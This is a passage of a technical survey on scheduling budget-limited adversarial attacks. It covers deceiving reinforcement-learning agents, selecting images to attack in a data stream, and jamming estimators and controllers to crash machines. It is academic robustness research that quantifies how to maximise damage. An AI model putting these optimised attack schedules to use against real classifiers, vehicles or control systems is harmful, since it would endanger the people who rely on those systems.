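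Sun and colleagues proved that four common families of heuristic can all miss the optimum in this way: those that suppress the best action, promote the worst, minimise the estimated value of the victim's action, or push the victim's behaviour as far as possible from normal. Their proofs show that bad cases exist but not how often they occur. Russo and Proutiere's grid suggests that a heuristic may also fall only slightly short of the optimum.

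### Budgets for the whole game

None of these attackers has to ration anything, unlike those in the study by Lu and colleagues. The victims in that study share a policy that the attackers know, and they do not know they are under attack.

Each step has two halves. First the attackers choose which victims to deceive and what false location to plant in each one's mind, and pay for it. Then every victim moves as if its false location were real, and collects a reward that depends on where it really was and where it ends up. Write $s$ for the victims' true locations, $b$ for the list of unspent budgets and $a$ for a joint attack. The least total reward that the attackers can hold the victims to, from step $t$ onwards, is

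$$V_t(s,b)=\min_{a}\;E\big[\,r(s,s')+V_{t+1}(s',\,b-\text{cost}(a))\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the victims' reward for the step and the minimum covers only attacks that the remaining budgets can pay for. This is the earlier recursion with a separate budget for each attacker.

The test has two attackers, two victims and five steps. The victims move around a ring of three locations, choosing to go left, go right or stay, and a move goes as intended with probability 0.8. Each attacker starts with a budget of 10 units. The first uses 3 units to attack one victim and 2 to attack the other, and the second uses 1 unit to attack either.

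The victims can occupy 9 combinations of locations, and the two budgets can take 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of values, so there are at most 1,089 situations per step. The attackers have at most 144 joint attacks in each situation. Five steps therefore need fewer than 800,000 evaluations, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

Under the optimal attack, the victims earned about 51% of what they earned unattacked and about 61% of what they earned when the attackers picked their actions at random. Random attacks therefore left the victims with about 84% of their normal earnings, so the optimal attack did roughly three times as much damage, cutting earnings by 49% rather than 16%.

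The random attackers chose at random whom to attack, when, and what to make them believe, so we can't tell from that large gap how much of the loss came from bad timing alone. Lu and colleagues did not test a threshold rule or a greedy rule, either of which would have been a stronger baseline.

The budgets are also less restrictive than they appear. The second attacker can spend at most 2 units per step, so 10 units are enough to attack both victims for the entire game. Only the first attacker, which would need 25 units to do the same, has to ration its budget. If one attacker were enough to fool a victim, the budgets would not constrain the attackers.

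### Budgets that refill

In their second version, the budgets refill at every step, so the state doesn't need to include them and there are 9 situations per step. The attackers still have to plan ahead, because where the victims end up affects later steps.

Dividing each step's budget is an allocation problem. Let $x_{ij}$ be the amount that attacker $j$ spends on victim $i$. The attackers choose these amounts to minimise

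$$\sum_k P(x,s,\sigma_k)\,V(\sigma_k)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i x_{ij}\le b_j,\quad x_{ij}\ge 0,$$

where $\sigma_k$ runs over the possible combinations of true and false locations, $P$ is the chance that the spending produces each one, and $V$ is what the victims will go on to earn from there. Dynamic programming supplies $V$ from the later steps, the allocation problem gives the value of the present step, and the two alternate back to the start of the game.

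The probability of fooling a victim rises in proportion to the budget spent on the attack, up to a maximum of 1. Reaching 1 takes a budget equal to the cube of the distance between attacker and victim, plus 0.0001, so an attacker at the victim's location needs only 0.0001. A fooled victim believes it is in one of the other locations, chosen at random.

The attackers are at the first and third locations, with budgets of 0.8 and 0.5 units per step. Deceiving a victim at either location takes almost no budget, and deceiving one at the middle location takes about 1 unit, which the attackers can supply together. The budget therefore runs short only when both victims are in the middle. The attackers can then fool one with certainty and the other with a probability of about 0.3, and the calculation finds which split does the most damage over the rest of the game.

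| | Budget for the whole game | Budget refilled each step |
|---|---|---|
| Units per attacker | 10 and 10 | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| What the attackers must track | locations and unspent budgets | locations only |
| Situations per step | at most 1,089 | 9 |
| Victims' earnings under optimal attack, against random attack | 61% | 52% |
| Victims' earnings under optimal attack, against no attack | 51% | 28% |
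| Implied earnings under random attack, against no attack | 84% | 54% |

The table doesn't show that refilling makes attackers stronger, because the two versions use different units, different rules for when an attack succeeds, and different random attackers. The random attackers in the refilled version always spent their whole budget and always split up to cover both victims, which probably explains why they did nearly two-thirds of the optimal damage there and only a third in the other version. A fair comparison would use the same success rule and the same total spending in both versions.

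### When more budget stops helping

A refilled budget that limits the attacker in one situation out of nine is close to saturation, the point beyond which a larger budget does no more damage. Two later studies by members of the same group varied the budget and found that point.

*Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who disguise objects they control instead of tampering with each victim's observations. All the victims see the same disguise, so the attackers can't deceive each one differently. In the budget test, three victims move around a three-by-three board. Most squares give them a reward of 5, one gives 10, and the two squares where attackers stand give only 1. The two attackers share a budget that refills at every step. An attacker can appear to be on a different square, which uses one unit of budget for each row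 and column between its real and apparent positions.

The researchers tried budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The victims earned less as the budget grew, up to 6, where the result matched that of attackers with no budget limit. No pair of disguises can use more than about 5 of the budget, because one attacker stands in the centre, at most 2 away from any square, and the other stands in the middle of an edge, at most 3 away. The extra budget therefore stops having an effect somewhere between 4 and about 5, and 6 was the first budget they tried above that point.

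Attackers with an unlimited camouflage budget can still do much less harm than the worst possible. On this board, they left the victims 39.0% of their normal earnings, whereas attackers who could deceive each victim separately would have left them 16.7%. On a ring of three locations, the figures were much closer, at 34.4% and 33.1%. Lu and colleagues prove that within a single step the gap is small when the delusion that most harms one victim also does nearly as much harm to the others.

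The second study, *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025), finds saturation for a different reason. It considers a poisoning attack, in which the victim trains in a world whose rules the attacker may have swapped. There are two possible worlds, equally likely, and each has its own best policy. The attacker knows which one is real and chooses which one to show the victim. Showing the second world when the first is real costs 1.5, and the reverse costs 2. The budget limits only the average cost. Unlike the victims so far, this one knows the probabilities with which the attacker shows each world and accounts for them.

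If the attacker lies with probability $p_1$ in the first world and $p_2$ in the second, it uses $0.75\,p_1+p_2$ units of budget on average. The victim's loss grows with the budget up to 0.711, then stays at about 44.3% of the reward the victim could have earned.

The attacker could hide the truth completely by always showing the second world, which would use an average budget of 0.75. The damage peaks at a slightly smaller budget because the victim has only a limited number of policies to choose from. When it can't tell the worlds apart, its best choice is a compromise that is optimal in neither. Once the evidence is weak enough for it to choose that compromise whatever it sees, weakening the evidence further doesn't change its behaviour. A variant that minimises the information reaching the victim, instead of directly maximising the damage, reached the same peak at a budget of 0.7285, slightly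 more than the direct attack needed.

Using more of the budget can be useless here. An attacker who swapped the two worlds every time would use 1.75 on average and do no damage, because a victim who knows the rule would swap them back. Even with a large budget, the best attacker uses less than half that amount.

### Spending early and holding back

An exact table contains the best attack for every situation, but it doesn't directly show the pattern of spending. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, give some idea of that pattern, although their adversary learned its schedule by trial and error. To train cautious agents, they pitted each agent against an adversary with a budget for the whole run. The adversary sees its remaining budget, as in the recursion.

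When the adversary changes the probabilities of what happens next, its remaining budget is divided by the factor by which it changed the probability of the event that then occurs. Suppose the victim slips with probability 0.1 and an adversary with a budget of 25 raises this to 0.5, a factor of 5. If the victim slips, the budget falls to 5. If it doesn't, the budget rises to 45, because the adversary lowered the probability of that outcome from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the adversary's probabilities, the average budget is still 25. A budget of 25 lets the adversary turn a run of bad luck that had a 4% chance into a certainty, so training against it prepares the victim for the worst 4% of outcomes.

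The test was a walk past a strip of lava, with the start close to the lava and the goal on the far side. At budgets of both 25 and 100, the adversary was most active at the beginning, where a single slip could end the run. With the larger budget, it also learned to make slips less frequent than they naturally were when the victim was in the middle of the walk, far from the lava and the goal. This gave it a chance to recover some budget before the victim came near the lava again.

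Individual runs showed three patterns. In some, the adversary used its whole budget at the start and pushed the victim into the lava. In others, it used its whole budget and failed, and the victim then continued undisturbed. In the third pattern, it used much of its budget early but kept a reserve, even helped the victim along the way, and then used the rest to push it next to the lava just before the goal. Helping the victim towards a more dangerous place is the same strategy as at the fork.

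This evidence is weaker than an exact solution. Nobody compared the adversary's spending with the true optimum, and in 2 of the 20 training runs with budgets of 25 or 100, the victim ended up standing by a wall and never reached the goal. The early spending may also be due more to the map, where the victim starts next to the lava, than to budgets in general.

### The price of exactness

Exact methods are difficult because of the size of the table. Each attacker with a whole-game budget of $b$ units multiplies the number of situations by $b+1$. Two attackers with 10 units each give 121 combinations, and two with 100 units each give 10,201. A third attacker with 100 units raises the count above a million, and the victims' positions multiply it further. Budgets that don't come in whole units have to be rounded, so the answer is optimal only for the rounded problem.

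Some of this growth is avoidable. The state doesn't need to track the budget of an attacker who can never run out. In the five-step game of Lu and colleagues, dropping the second attacker's budget reduces the number of situations from 1,089 to 99. Penalizing each unit spent removes the budgets from the state altogether, but, as described earlier, there may be no penalty that yields the best plan for a hard cap.

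The polynomial-time result of McMahan and colleagues does not remove the obstacle either, because the time is polynomial in the size of the victim's world written out state by state, and that list is enormous for a team of agents or a screen full of pixels. Russo and Proutiere call the problem intractable outside toy examples and train their larger attacks by reinforcement learning. In Pong, they first reduced the screen to four numbers, the positions of the ball and the two paddles, and let the attacker shift one of them by one pixel. After 500 games of training, the victim's score had dropped from the maximum to close to the minimum.

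Sun and colleagues reduce the number of choices the attacker has to consider. An attacker who picks a false image has as many options as there are images, but the image matters only through its effect on the victim's behaviour, and an Atari agent has at most 18 moves. Their attacker therefore learns which way to push the victim's choice, and a separate calculation finds an image that does it. This method is optimal in principle, but a learned version is not guaranteed to be.

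Occasionally, an attack can be checked against the game's worst possible score. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, that score is −200. The attack of Sun and colleagues lowered the victim's score to −199.45, leaving almost no room for improvement. An earlier kind of learned attack, with the same amount of training, lowered it only to −128. That result alone would have made the victim look far more robust than it was.

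## Attacking a data stream whose items pass only once

Exact methods need a model of what happens next, and trained attackers need a long period of practice. An attacker who intercepts live data may have neither. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who sits between a car's sensors and its control system. In the paper's setting, a classifier receives $n$ items one at a time. The attacker sees each item as it arrives, works out how much damage an attack on it would do, and must either attack at once or lose the chance. The attacker can attack at most $k$ items, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

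An item's value is the damage from attacking it, measured by the classifier's loss on the altered item. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Attacking one item doesn't affect the others. The attacker knows $n$, for instance by deciding in advance how long to stay active, and the items arrive in random order. The only quantity missing from the recursion is the value of saving an attack for later, which the attacker has to estimate from the stream because the values still to come are unknown.

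### One attack

With a budget of one, this is the secretary problem. An employer interviews $n$ candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best. The employer can rank the candidates seen so far but knows nothing about the rest. *Secretary Problems with Convex Costs* (Barman, Umboh and colleagues, 2011) describes Dynkin's rule, which is to reject about the first 37% of candidates and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before.

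The 37% comes from a short calculation. Suppose the employer rejects the first $t$ candidates. The best candidate is equally likely to be in any position $i$. If $i$ is later than $t$, the employer reaches that candidate only if nobody in between was good enough to hire, which means that the best of the first $i-1$ candidates was among the first $t$. The probability of that is $t/(i-1)$, so the chance of success is

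$$\frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=t+1}^{n}\frac{1}{i-1}\;\approx\; c\,\ln\frac1c,\qquad c=\frac tn .$$

This is largest at $c=1/e\approx0.368$, where it also equals $1/e$. No rule does better when $n$ is large. The employer fails if the best candidate is among those rejected at the start (37% of the time) or if the employer hires a good candidate before reaching the best one (26%).

### Several attacks

In the $k$-secretary problem, the employer makes $k$ hires and wants the largest total value. The usual measure of a hiring rule is its competitive ratio, the fraction of the best total possible in hindsight that the rule is guaranteed to reach on average. A rule with ratio 0.4 collects at least 40% of the sum of the $k$ largest values, averaged over all arrival orders, whatever the values are.

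Albers and Ladewig (2019), in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, show that simple rules of this kind do worst when the top $k$ items are almost equally valuable and all the others are worthless. The rules' competitive ratio is therefore the average probability of picking a top-$k$ item.

The rules that Mladenovic and colleagues compare all watch a first portion of the stream without attacking, and then attack items that beat something they saw there. They differ in the comparison:

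- OPTIMISTIC keeps the $k$ best sampled values. The first attack has to beat the lowest of them, the second attack the next lowest, and so on.
- SINGLE-REF, by Albers and Ladewig, compares every item with one sampled value of a chosen rank, and attacks the first $k$ items that beat it.
- VIRTUAL keeps a running list of the $k$ best values so far. An item that enters the list displaces the lowest one, and the attacker attacks only if the displaced value came from the sample. The sample put only $k$ values on the list, so the attacker can never exceed the budget.

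Mladenovic and colleagues found VIRTUAL's last condition too cautious. Their own rule, VIRTUAL+, replaces it with a counter:

1. Watch the first $t$ items, attack none, and list the $k$ highest values.
2. When a later item's value is at least the lowest on the list, and fewer than $k$ attacks have been made, attack it. Put its value on the list and drop the lowest.
3. Stop when the budget runs out or the stream ends.

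A top-$k$ item always qualifies for the list, so the attacker misses it only if it arrives during the sample or after the budget has run out. The competitive ratio is therefore

$$C_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=t}^{n-1}\Pr[\text{fewer than }k\text{ attacks after }j\text{ items}].$$

The paper's main theorem gives a formula for this in terms of the sampled share $\alpha=t/n$. It holds for any $k\ge2$, provided the order is random, the attacker sees true values, and $n$ is large. For two attacks the formula is $3\alpha(1-\alpha)+2\alpha^2\ln\alpha$, which peaks at 0.427 when the attacker watches the first 38% of the stream.

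| Budget $k$ | VIRTUAL | SINGLE-REF | VIRTUAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.412 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.445 | 0.457 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.479 | 0.477 |

Mladenovic and colleagues state that VIRTUAL+ has the best ratio of any single-threshold rule for $k$ below 5. Albers and Ladewig's earlier figures support this for two and three attacks but not for four, where SINGLE-REF is very slightly ahead. More complicated rules also beat VIRTUAL+. For two attacks, Albers and Ladewig cite one with a ratio of 0.492.

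A more serious weakness of VIRTUAL+ is that its ratio can't exceed about 0.63 for large budgets. Its best sample stays at about 37% of the stream even for $k=600$, and the attacker gives up every valuable item in it. SINGLE-REF reaches 0.75 at $k=100$. A rule that Kleinberg published in 2005 guarantees a ratio of $1-5/\sqrt k$, which is useless for small budgets but comes to 0.84 at $k=1000$. *Optimal k-Secretary with Logarithmic Memory* (2025) gives the same kind of guarantee, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows, while storing far fewer than $k$ values.

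### A stream of ten

In a stream of ten items with values 4, 10, 2, 5, 3, 6, 9, 1, 8, 7, an attacker with a budget of two watches the first four, about 38%, and lists the two highest values, 10 and 5.

| Item | Value | List on arrival | VIRTUAL+ | VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10, 5 | pass | pass |
| 6 | 6 | 10, 5 | attack | attack |
| 7 | 9 | 10, 6 | attack | pass |
| 8 | 1 | 10, 9 | budget used | pass |
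| 9 | 8 | 10, 9 | budget used | pass |
| 10 | 7 | 10, 9 | budget used | pass |

VIRTUAL skips item 7 because its value of 9 displaces the 6, which arrived after the sample. VIRTUAL+ collects 15 and VIRTUAL collects 6. The best total in hindsight is 10 + 9 = 19, but neither algorithm could have taken the 10.

Averaged over all orders of these ten values, VIRTUAL+ collects 12.4, or 65% of the optimum, while attacking two items at random collects 11. VIRTUAL+ gains little over random choice here because the values are spread evenly. If only two of the ten items were worth anything, VIRTUAL+ would get 48% of the optimum and random choice 20%.

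### Seeing values through a substitute

An attacker rarely has a copy of the victim model, so Mladenovic and colleagues assume the attacker has trained a substitute for a similar task. The attacker alters each item to fool the substitute and uses the substitute's loss on the altered item to estimate the item's true value. This estimate is somewhat informative because alterations that fool one model often fool another.

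A second theorem covers errors in the estimated values of items. If each item truly among the top $k$ also appears to be in the top $k$ with probability at least $\gamma$, and the estimates are independent, then VIRTUAL+ has a competitive ratio of at least $\gamma C$, where $C$ is its ratio without errors. In a simulation with 100 items worth 1 to 100, random errors hardly affected any of the rules, but the errors were small, with a standard deviation of about 3.

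Real substitutes are much less accurate. Of the 1,000 most valuable images in a set of 10,000 handwritten digits, only 324 were in the substitute's top 1,000 under one attack method, and 230 under another. Chance alone would give about 100. With $\gamma$ near 0.3, the theorem guarantees at most about a fifth of the optimum. Even that guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because all the estimates come from a single substitute, so their errors are probably related.

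### What the experiments found

Mladenovic and colleagues tested on three image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They shuffled the images into random order, 1,000 times for the first two collections and five times for ImageNet, and tried budgets of 10, 100 and 1,000 attacks. The attacker could not query the victim. The fool rate is the share of the $k$ attacks that made the victim choose a wrong label. The hindsight optimum picks images by their true values. "Hardened" classifiers were trained on altered images. The table gives fool rates in percent for FGSM, an attack that alters an image in a single step.

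| Victim | $k$ | Random | OPTIMISTIC | VIRTUAL | SINGLE-REF | VIRTUAL+ | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 64.1 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 45.7 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 72.3 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60.7 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.2 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.7 |
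| ImageNet | 1,000 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| MNIST, hardened | 10 | 2.1 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 62.0 | 68.2 | 80.0 |
| MNIST, hardened | 1,000 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 12.7 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 10 | 31.9 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 1,000 | 32.5 | 61.9 | 68.9 | 48.6 | 91.7 | 97.2 |

Selection matters most against the hardened digit classifier. Random attacks fool it 2% of the time, and ten well-chosen ones 68% of the time.

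SINGLE-REF's poor results at $k=1000$ are due more to its settings than to the rule. Nobody had computed good settings for budgets above 100, so Mladenovic and colleagues searched for some. They chose to watch the first 13% of the stream and compare each later image with the 40th best value seen in that part. Only about 270 of the remaining 8,700 images would be expected to beat that value, far too few for a budget of 1,000.

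The fool rates are much closer to the optimum than the theorems guarantee, mostly because fooling the classifier is easier than picking the most valuable images. On CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, VIRTUAL+ picked only 4% of the ten most valuable images and collected 39% of the best possible total loss, yet its fool rate was 96% of the optimum because many images outside the top ten also fool the classifier. The competitive ratio is therefore very pessimistic for an attacker who needs only a wrong label.

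Two results depend on how well the substitute's loss predicts success on the victim. PGD, which refines its alteration over 40 steps, succeeds more often than FGSM on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images (70% against 59% at $k=100$). When VIRTUAL+ chooses the images, FGSM succeeds more often (86% against 80%), because many PGD attacks reach a high loss on the substitute but fail on the victim, which misleads the selection. Hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers were also easier to fool than ordinary ones when the attacker could choose the images (97% against 86% for FGSM at $k=100$), because fewer attacks worked on them but the ones that did were easier to identify.

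The PGD results on ordinary MNIST classifiers are hard to interpret. Random choice scored 68% at $k=1000$ and the hindsight optimum 50%, which shouldn't happen if both were tested on the same victim models. The random scores varied by about 18 points, so the two scores may have come from different pairs of models.

### When each attack has a cost

Mladenovic and colleagues justify the budget by the risk of detection, but they assign no cost to attacks within it. The effect of a fixed cost $c$ per attack follows from their first theorem, although they don't derive it. An item of value $v$ is then worth $v-c$ to the attacker, or zero if $v-c$ is negative, since the attacker can let the item pass. Subtracting the same cost from every value doesn't change their order, so the list works as before, except that the attacker skips any item whose value doesn't exceed $c$. The theorem holds for any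 set of non-negative values, so on average the attacker still gets at least the share $C_k$ of the best net gain possible in hindsight.

The lowest value on the list minus the cost is a rough estimate of the saved value in the recursion. If that value is below the cost, only the floor matters.

At a cost of 7 per attack in the stream of ten, the floor rules out the 6, so the attacker attacks only the 9 for a net gain of 2. Without the floor, VIRTUAL+ would net 15 − 14 = 1. At a cost of 10, no item is worth attacking. The floor makes the attacker skip them all, whereas VIRTUAL+ without it would lose 5. The attacker can skip a whole stream without knowing the future, since it needs only the value and cost of each item as it arrives.

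A rising cost is harder to handle because, as in the six-step example, an early attack that costs little makes later ones cost more. Barman and colleagues study the general form of this problem, where profit is total value minus a convex cost (each further unit costs at least as much as the last). Their rule learns a threshold from the sample and accepts everything above it. It sets the threshold high because a few bad choices can make the profit negative. The rule guarantees a small constant share of the best profit. If costs fell with each attack instead, the only plans that avoid a loss might be to attack everything or nothing, and Barman and colleagues point out that no useful guarantee is then possible.

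Attacks may also use different amounts of the budget, for instance when some items need larger changes. *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem* (2026) proves that no rule can guarantee $1/e$ in that case. The best known guarantee is 1/5.59, or about 18%.

### Streams that are not shuffled

These guarantees assume a random order, and the experiments produced one by shuffling the data. Real streams have patterns. If the ten values above arrived from highest to lowest, VIRTUAL+ would never attack, and if they arrived from lowest to highest, it would attack the 5 and the 6 for a total of 11 out of a possible 19. A car's sensor data is more like these ordered cases than a shuffled set of photographs, because dangerous moments cluster around corners and junctions.

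*The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order* (2026) gives an attacker a rule for making a single pick using advance estimates of the items' values. The rule follows the estimates unless one turns out badly wrong, in which case it switches to Dynkin's rule. If no estimate is off by more than 10%, the attacker gets at least 82% of the best value. The guarantee falls to 22% when the estimates can be arbitrarily bad, which is less than the 37% for an attacker who ignores them. When the stream's length is uncertain but the attacker knows how likely each length is, *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates* (2023) shows that a rule with one fixed threshold has at least $1/e$ of the best rule's chance of picking the top item.

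Many victims' decisions also depend on earlier items, so an attack on one item affects the next decisions. The attack in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) targets classifiers that look at the last few inputs together. It greedily alters an input whenever that causes an error and the average change so far is within the budget, without saving budget for later. *INTARG* (2026) targets a forecaster and may alter only a set fraction of time steps. Much like Lin's rule for game-playing agents, it attacks when the victim's confidence exceeds a threshold. The attacker in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe et al., 2022) predicts the coming items and plans each alteration around them. This attack achieved on average 98% of the effect of an ideal attack that sees the real future, which suggests that for victims with memory, a decent forecast of the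 stream can make up for most of the disadvantage of not seeing the future.

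## Jamming a controller or estimator with limited energy

When a system tracks a moving object or balances a machine, each step depends on earlier ones, whereas a classifier labels each photograph independently. An attacker can exploit this dependence by jamming, which means briefly transmitting radio noise so that a message fails to arrive. Engineers call this a denial-of-service attack. A battery-powered jammer's attack budget is its fixed supply of energy.

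Most of the theory concerns classical estimators and controllers, which engineers calculate from a known model of the physical system rather than learn from training data. Their fixed formulas allow an exact solution to the scheduling problem, which serves as a benchmark for attacks on learned controllers.

### Why jams do most damage together

A sensor watches a process whose state changes by $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+w_k$, where $w_k$ is random noise with variance $Q$. The sensor calculates its best estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model with noisy measurements, and sends the result by radio to a remote estimator. If the message arrives, the estimator adopts it. If not, the estimator applies the model to its own previous estimate. For a state that is a single number, the variance of its error is

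$$P_k=\begin{cases}\bar P & \text{if the message arrives,}\\ A^2P_{k-1}+Q & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar P$ is the error of the sensor's own estimate.

With $A=1.2$, $Q=1$ and $\bar P=1$, one lost message raises the error to 2.44, a second in a row to 4.51 and a third to 7.50, but a single arrival brings it back to 1. Three jams in a row therefore add 1.44 + 3.51 + 6.50 = 11.45 to the total error, compared with 6.39 for a pair plus a single jam and 3 × 1.44 = 4.32 for three separate jams.

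Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2015) proved in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling With Energy Constraint* that, if every unjammed message arrives, an attacker with a fixed number of jams does the most damage by using them in one unbroken block. They also pose the problem for a classical controller in *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System*, where the attacker tries to maximize the cost of control.

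Real radio links also lose messages by chance, which makes the position of the jamming block matter. Qin, Li and colleagues showed in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling with Energy Constraint over Packet-Dropping Networks* that a block at the end maximizes the error at the last step, while a block in the middle maximizes the average error.

Counting runs of lost messages explains both results. The error at any step gains one increment if the latest message failed, another if the latest two failed, and so on. The expected total error is a sum over all runs of consecutive steps, each weighted by the probability that every message in the run fails. A jam raises that probability for every run that contains it, and jams in the same run multiply each other's effect. Over seven steps, the middle step belongs to 16 runs and the first step to only 7, so a block of jams in the middle affects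 the most runs. The final error depends only on runs that end at the last step.

### Few strong jams or many weak ones

An attacker who can vary the power of a jam also has to decide how many jams to make from a given amount of energy. Qin, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network*, work this out for a channel where stronger noise makes a lost message more likely. In one of their examples, the attacker has 50 units of energy, 30 steps, and a choice of power between 2 and 20 units per jam. Their channel formula gives these loss probabilities:

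| Number of jams | Power of each | Probability that a jammed message fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 23% |
| 8 | 6.25 | 71% |
| 6 | 8.3 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 98% |

Six jams produce the largest final error, and eight the largest average error. Twenty-five weak jams cause less error because most messages get through, and each message that arrives removes the error built up so far. Two strong jams almost always work, but the block is too short for the error to grow much.

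If even the weakest permitted jam nearly always succeeds, the attacker does best to jam for as many consecutive steps as the energy allows. With 200 units of energy and powers between 20 and 50, the best attack is ten consecutive jams at power 20, each of which stops a message 98% of the time. When the conditions for this result don't hold, the attacker can compare every possible number of jams, since there are no more of these than there are steps.

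An attacker who overhears the estimator's acknowledgements knows which messages arrived and can adjust its jamming schedule. Qin and colleagues solve this version of the problem by dynamic programming, with the current error and the remaining energy as the state. In their simulations, the adaptive schedule did more damage than the best fixed block.

### When the best policy is a threshold on the error

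The adaptive schedule becomes simpler if the attacker's objective penalizes energy use and there is no hard limit. Qin and colleagues prove that the optimal power then never decreases as the current error increases. If the attacker can only switch the jammer on or off, the optimal schedule jams only when the error is above a threshold, which may change from step to step.

The threshold arises because the error grows with each consecutive lost message. In the example with $A=1.2$, suppose a jam raises the probability of losing a message by 0.6. Jamming then raises the next error by an average of 0.6 × 1.44 = 0.86 straight after an arrival, 2.11 after one lost message, and 3.90 after two. With a penalty of 2 per jam, a greedy rule that counts only the next error would wait until one message had been lost by chance. The optimal threshold can be lower, because an early jam also increases the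 gain from the next one, as in the paired attack described earlier.

By the same reasoning, the no-attack policy is optimal if the process is stable ($A$ below 1) and the penalty for jamming is high enough, because the error is bounded. In an unstable process the error is unbounded, so however high the penalty, a long enough run of chance losses eventually makes a jam worthwhile, and the attacker does best to wait for such a run.

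Thresholds also appear when one attacker faces several systems. *Attack Allocation on Remote State Estimation in Multi-Systems* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who can jam only some of the channels at each moment. Unused capacity doesn't carry over, as with budgets that refill at every step. The state is the time since each system's last successful message, which determines that system's error. For two systems, a curve divides the possible pairs of these times into a region where the attacker should jam the first system and one where it should jam the second. If the systems are identical, a greedy rule that maximizes the expected error at the next step is optimal. This is one of the few cases where a greedy rule has been proved optimal.

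Zhang, Fan and Fu (2025), in *Optimal DoS attack scheduling against multi-systems remote state estimation*, used reinforcement learning to train the attacker on a similar problem with simulated chemical reactors. The estimators were still classical. The main one of their two learned schedulers, a variant of DQN, did 15% to 30% more damage than a greedy rule across four settings. The greedy rule is optimal when the systems are identical, so the gap must come from differences between the reactors or from randomness in the rule, which the paper labels "Greedy Random". Jamming the channels in rotation did slightly worse than choosing at random in all four settings. Rotation spreads the jams as evenly as possible instead of grouping them in a block.

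The sensor may also respond to jamming by transmitting with more power. *Stochastic Game in Remote Estimation under DoS Attacks* (Ding, Dey and colleagues, 2017) penalizes both sides for the power they use. Under suitable conditions, each side's optimal power is monotone in the time since the last arrival, and with a finite set of power levels it changes at fixed thresholds, so the structure still holds when the opponent adapts.

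### How many jams it takes to crash a controller

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) extend this work to learned controllers in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*. They simulated an upright pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, each with four controllers. One is a classical linear controller that calculates a new command at every tick of 0.04 or 0.05 seconds. The other three learned by reinforcement learning to choose both a command and how long to keep it, up to eight ticks, and each was trained with a different reward for updating rarely. A safety layer takes over from the learned controllers when it predicts danger.

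The attacker can block the channel for up to eight ticks at a time. During a block, the motor keeps executing the last command it received, and the safety layer can't intervene because its commands use the same channel.

Their main theorem gives a minimum number of jammed ticks, $N^\ast$, needed to cause a crash:

$$N^\ast\;\ge\;\left\lceil\frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G_1}\right\rceil .$$

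$V$ is a weighted squared distance between the machine's state and perfect balance. $V_0$ is its starting value, and $V_{\text{crit}}$ is its smallest value on the edge of the safe region. $G_1$ is the largest factor by which the distance $\sqrt{V}$ can grow in one tick while the motor keeps the command that suits perfect balance. The brackets mean rounding up.

Each jammed tick multiplies $V$ by at most $G_1^2$, and by assumption $V$ shrinks whenever an update gets through. So after $N$ jammed ticks, however they are spaced, $V$ is at most $V_0G_1^{2N}$. A crash requires $V$ to reach $V_{\text{crit}}$, so $V_0G_1^{2N}$ must be at least $V_{\text{crit}}$, and solving for $N$ gives the bound.

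The theorem requires $G_1$ to exceed 1. Otherwise, the machine never drifts away from balance while the attacker jams, so no number of jams can crash it, at least in the simplified linear model used in the proof. In that case, an attacker who wants a crash and is penalized for jamming should not attack.

For the pendulum, $G_1=1.22$ and $\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)=3.29$, so $V$ has to grow about 27-fold. Dividing 3.29 by $2\ln 1.22$ gives about 8.3, which rounds up to 9 ticks, or 0.45 seconds. In simulation, a single block starting immediately needed 30 ticks, or 1.5 seconds, to crash the linear controller in at least 95% of runs.

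The gap arises mainly because the two numbers measure different things. The bound assumes that the pendulum moves in the worst possible direction at every tick, so its distance from balance grows by 22% per tick. Growing 27-fold over 30 ticks corresponds to only about 5.6% per tick. The measured number also has to cover nearly all starting positions, including those close to balance, which take longest to upset. The theorem also ignores the push from the stale command and the difference between the real dynamics and the linear model. The bound was also well below the measured number for the other two machines, at 3 ticks against 30 for the cart and 5 against more than 80 for the quadrotor.

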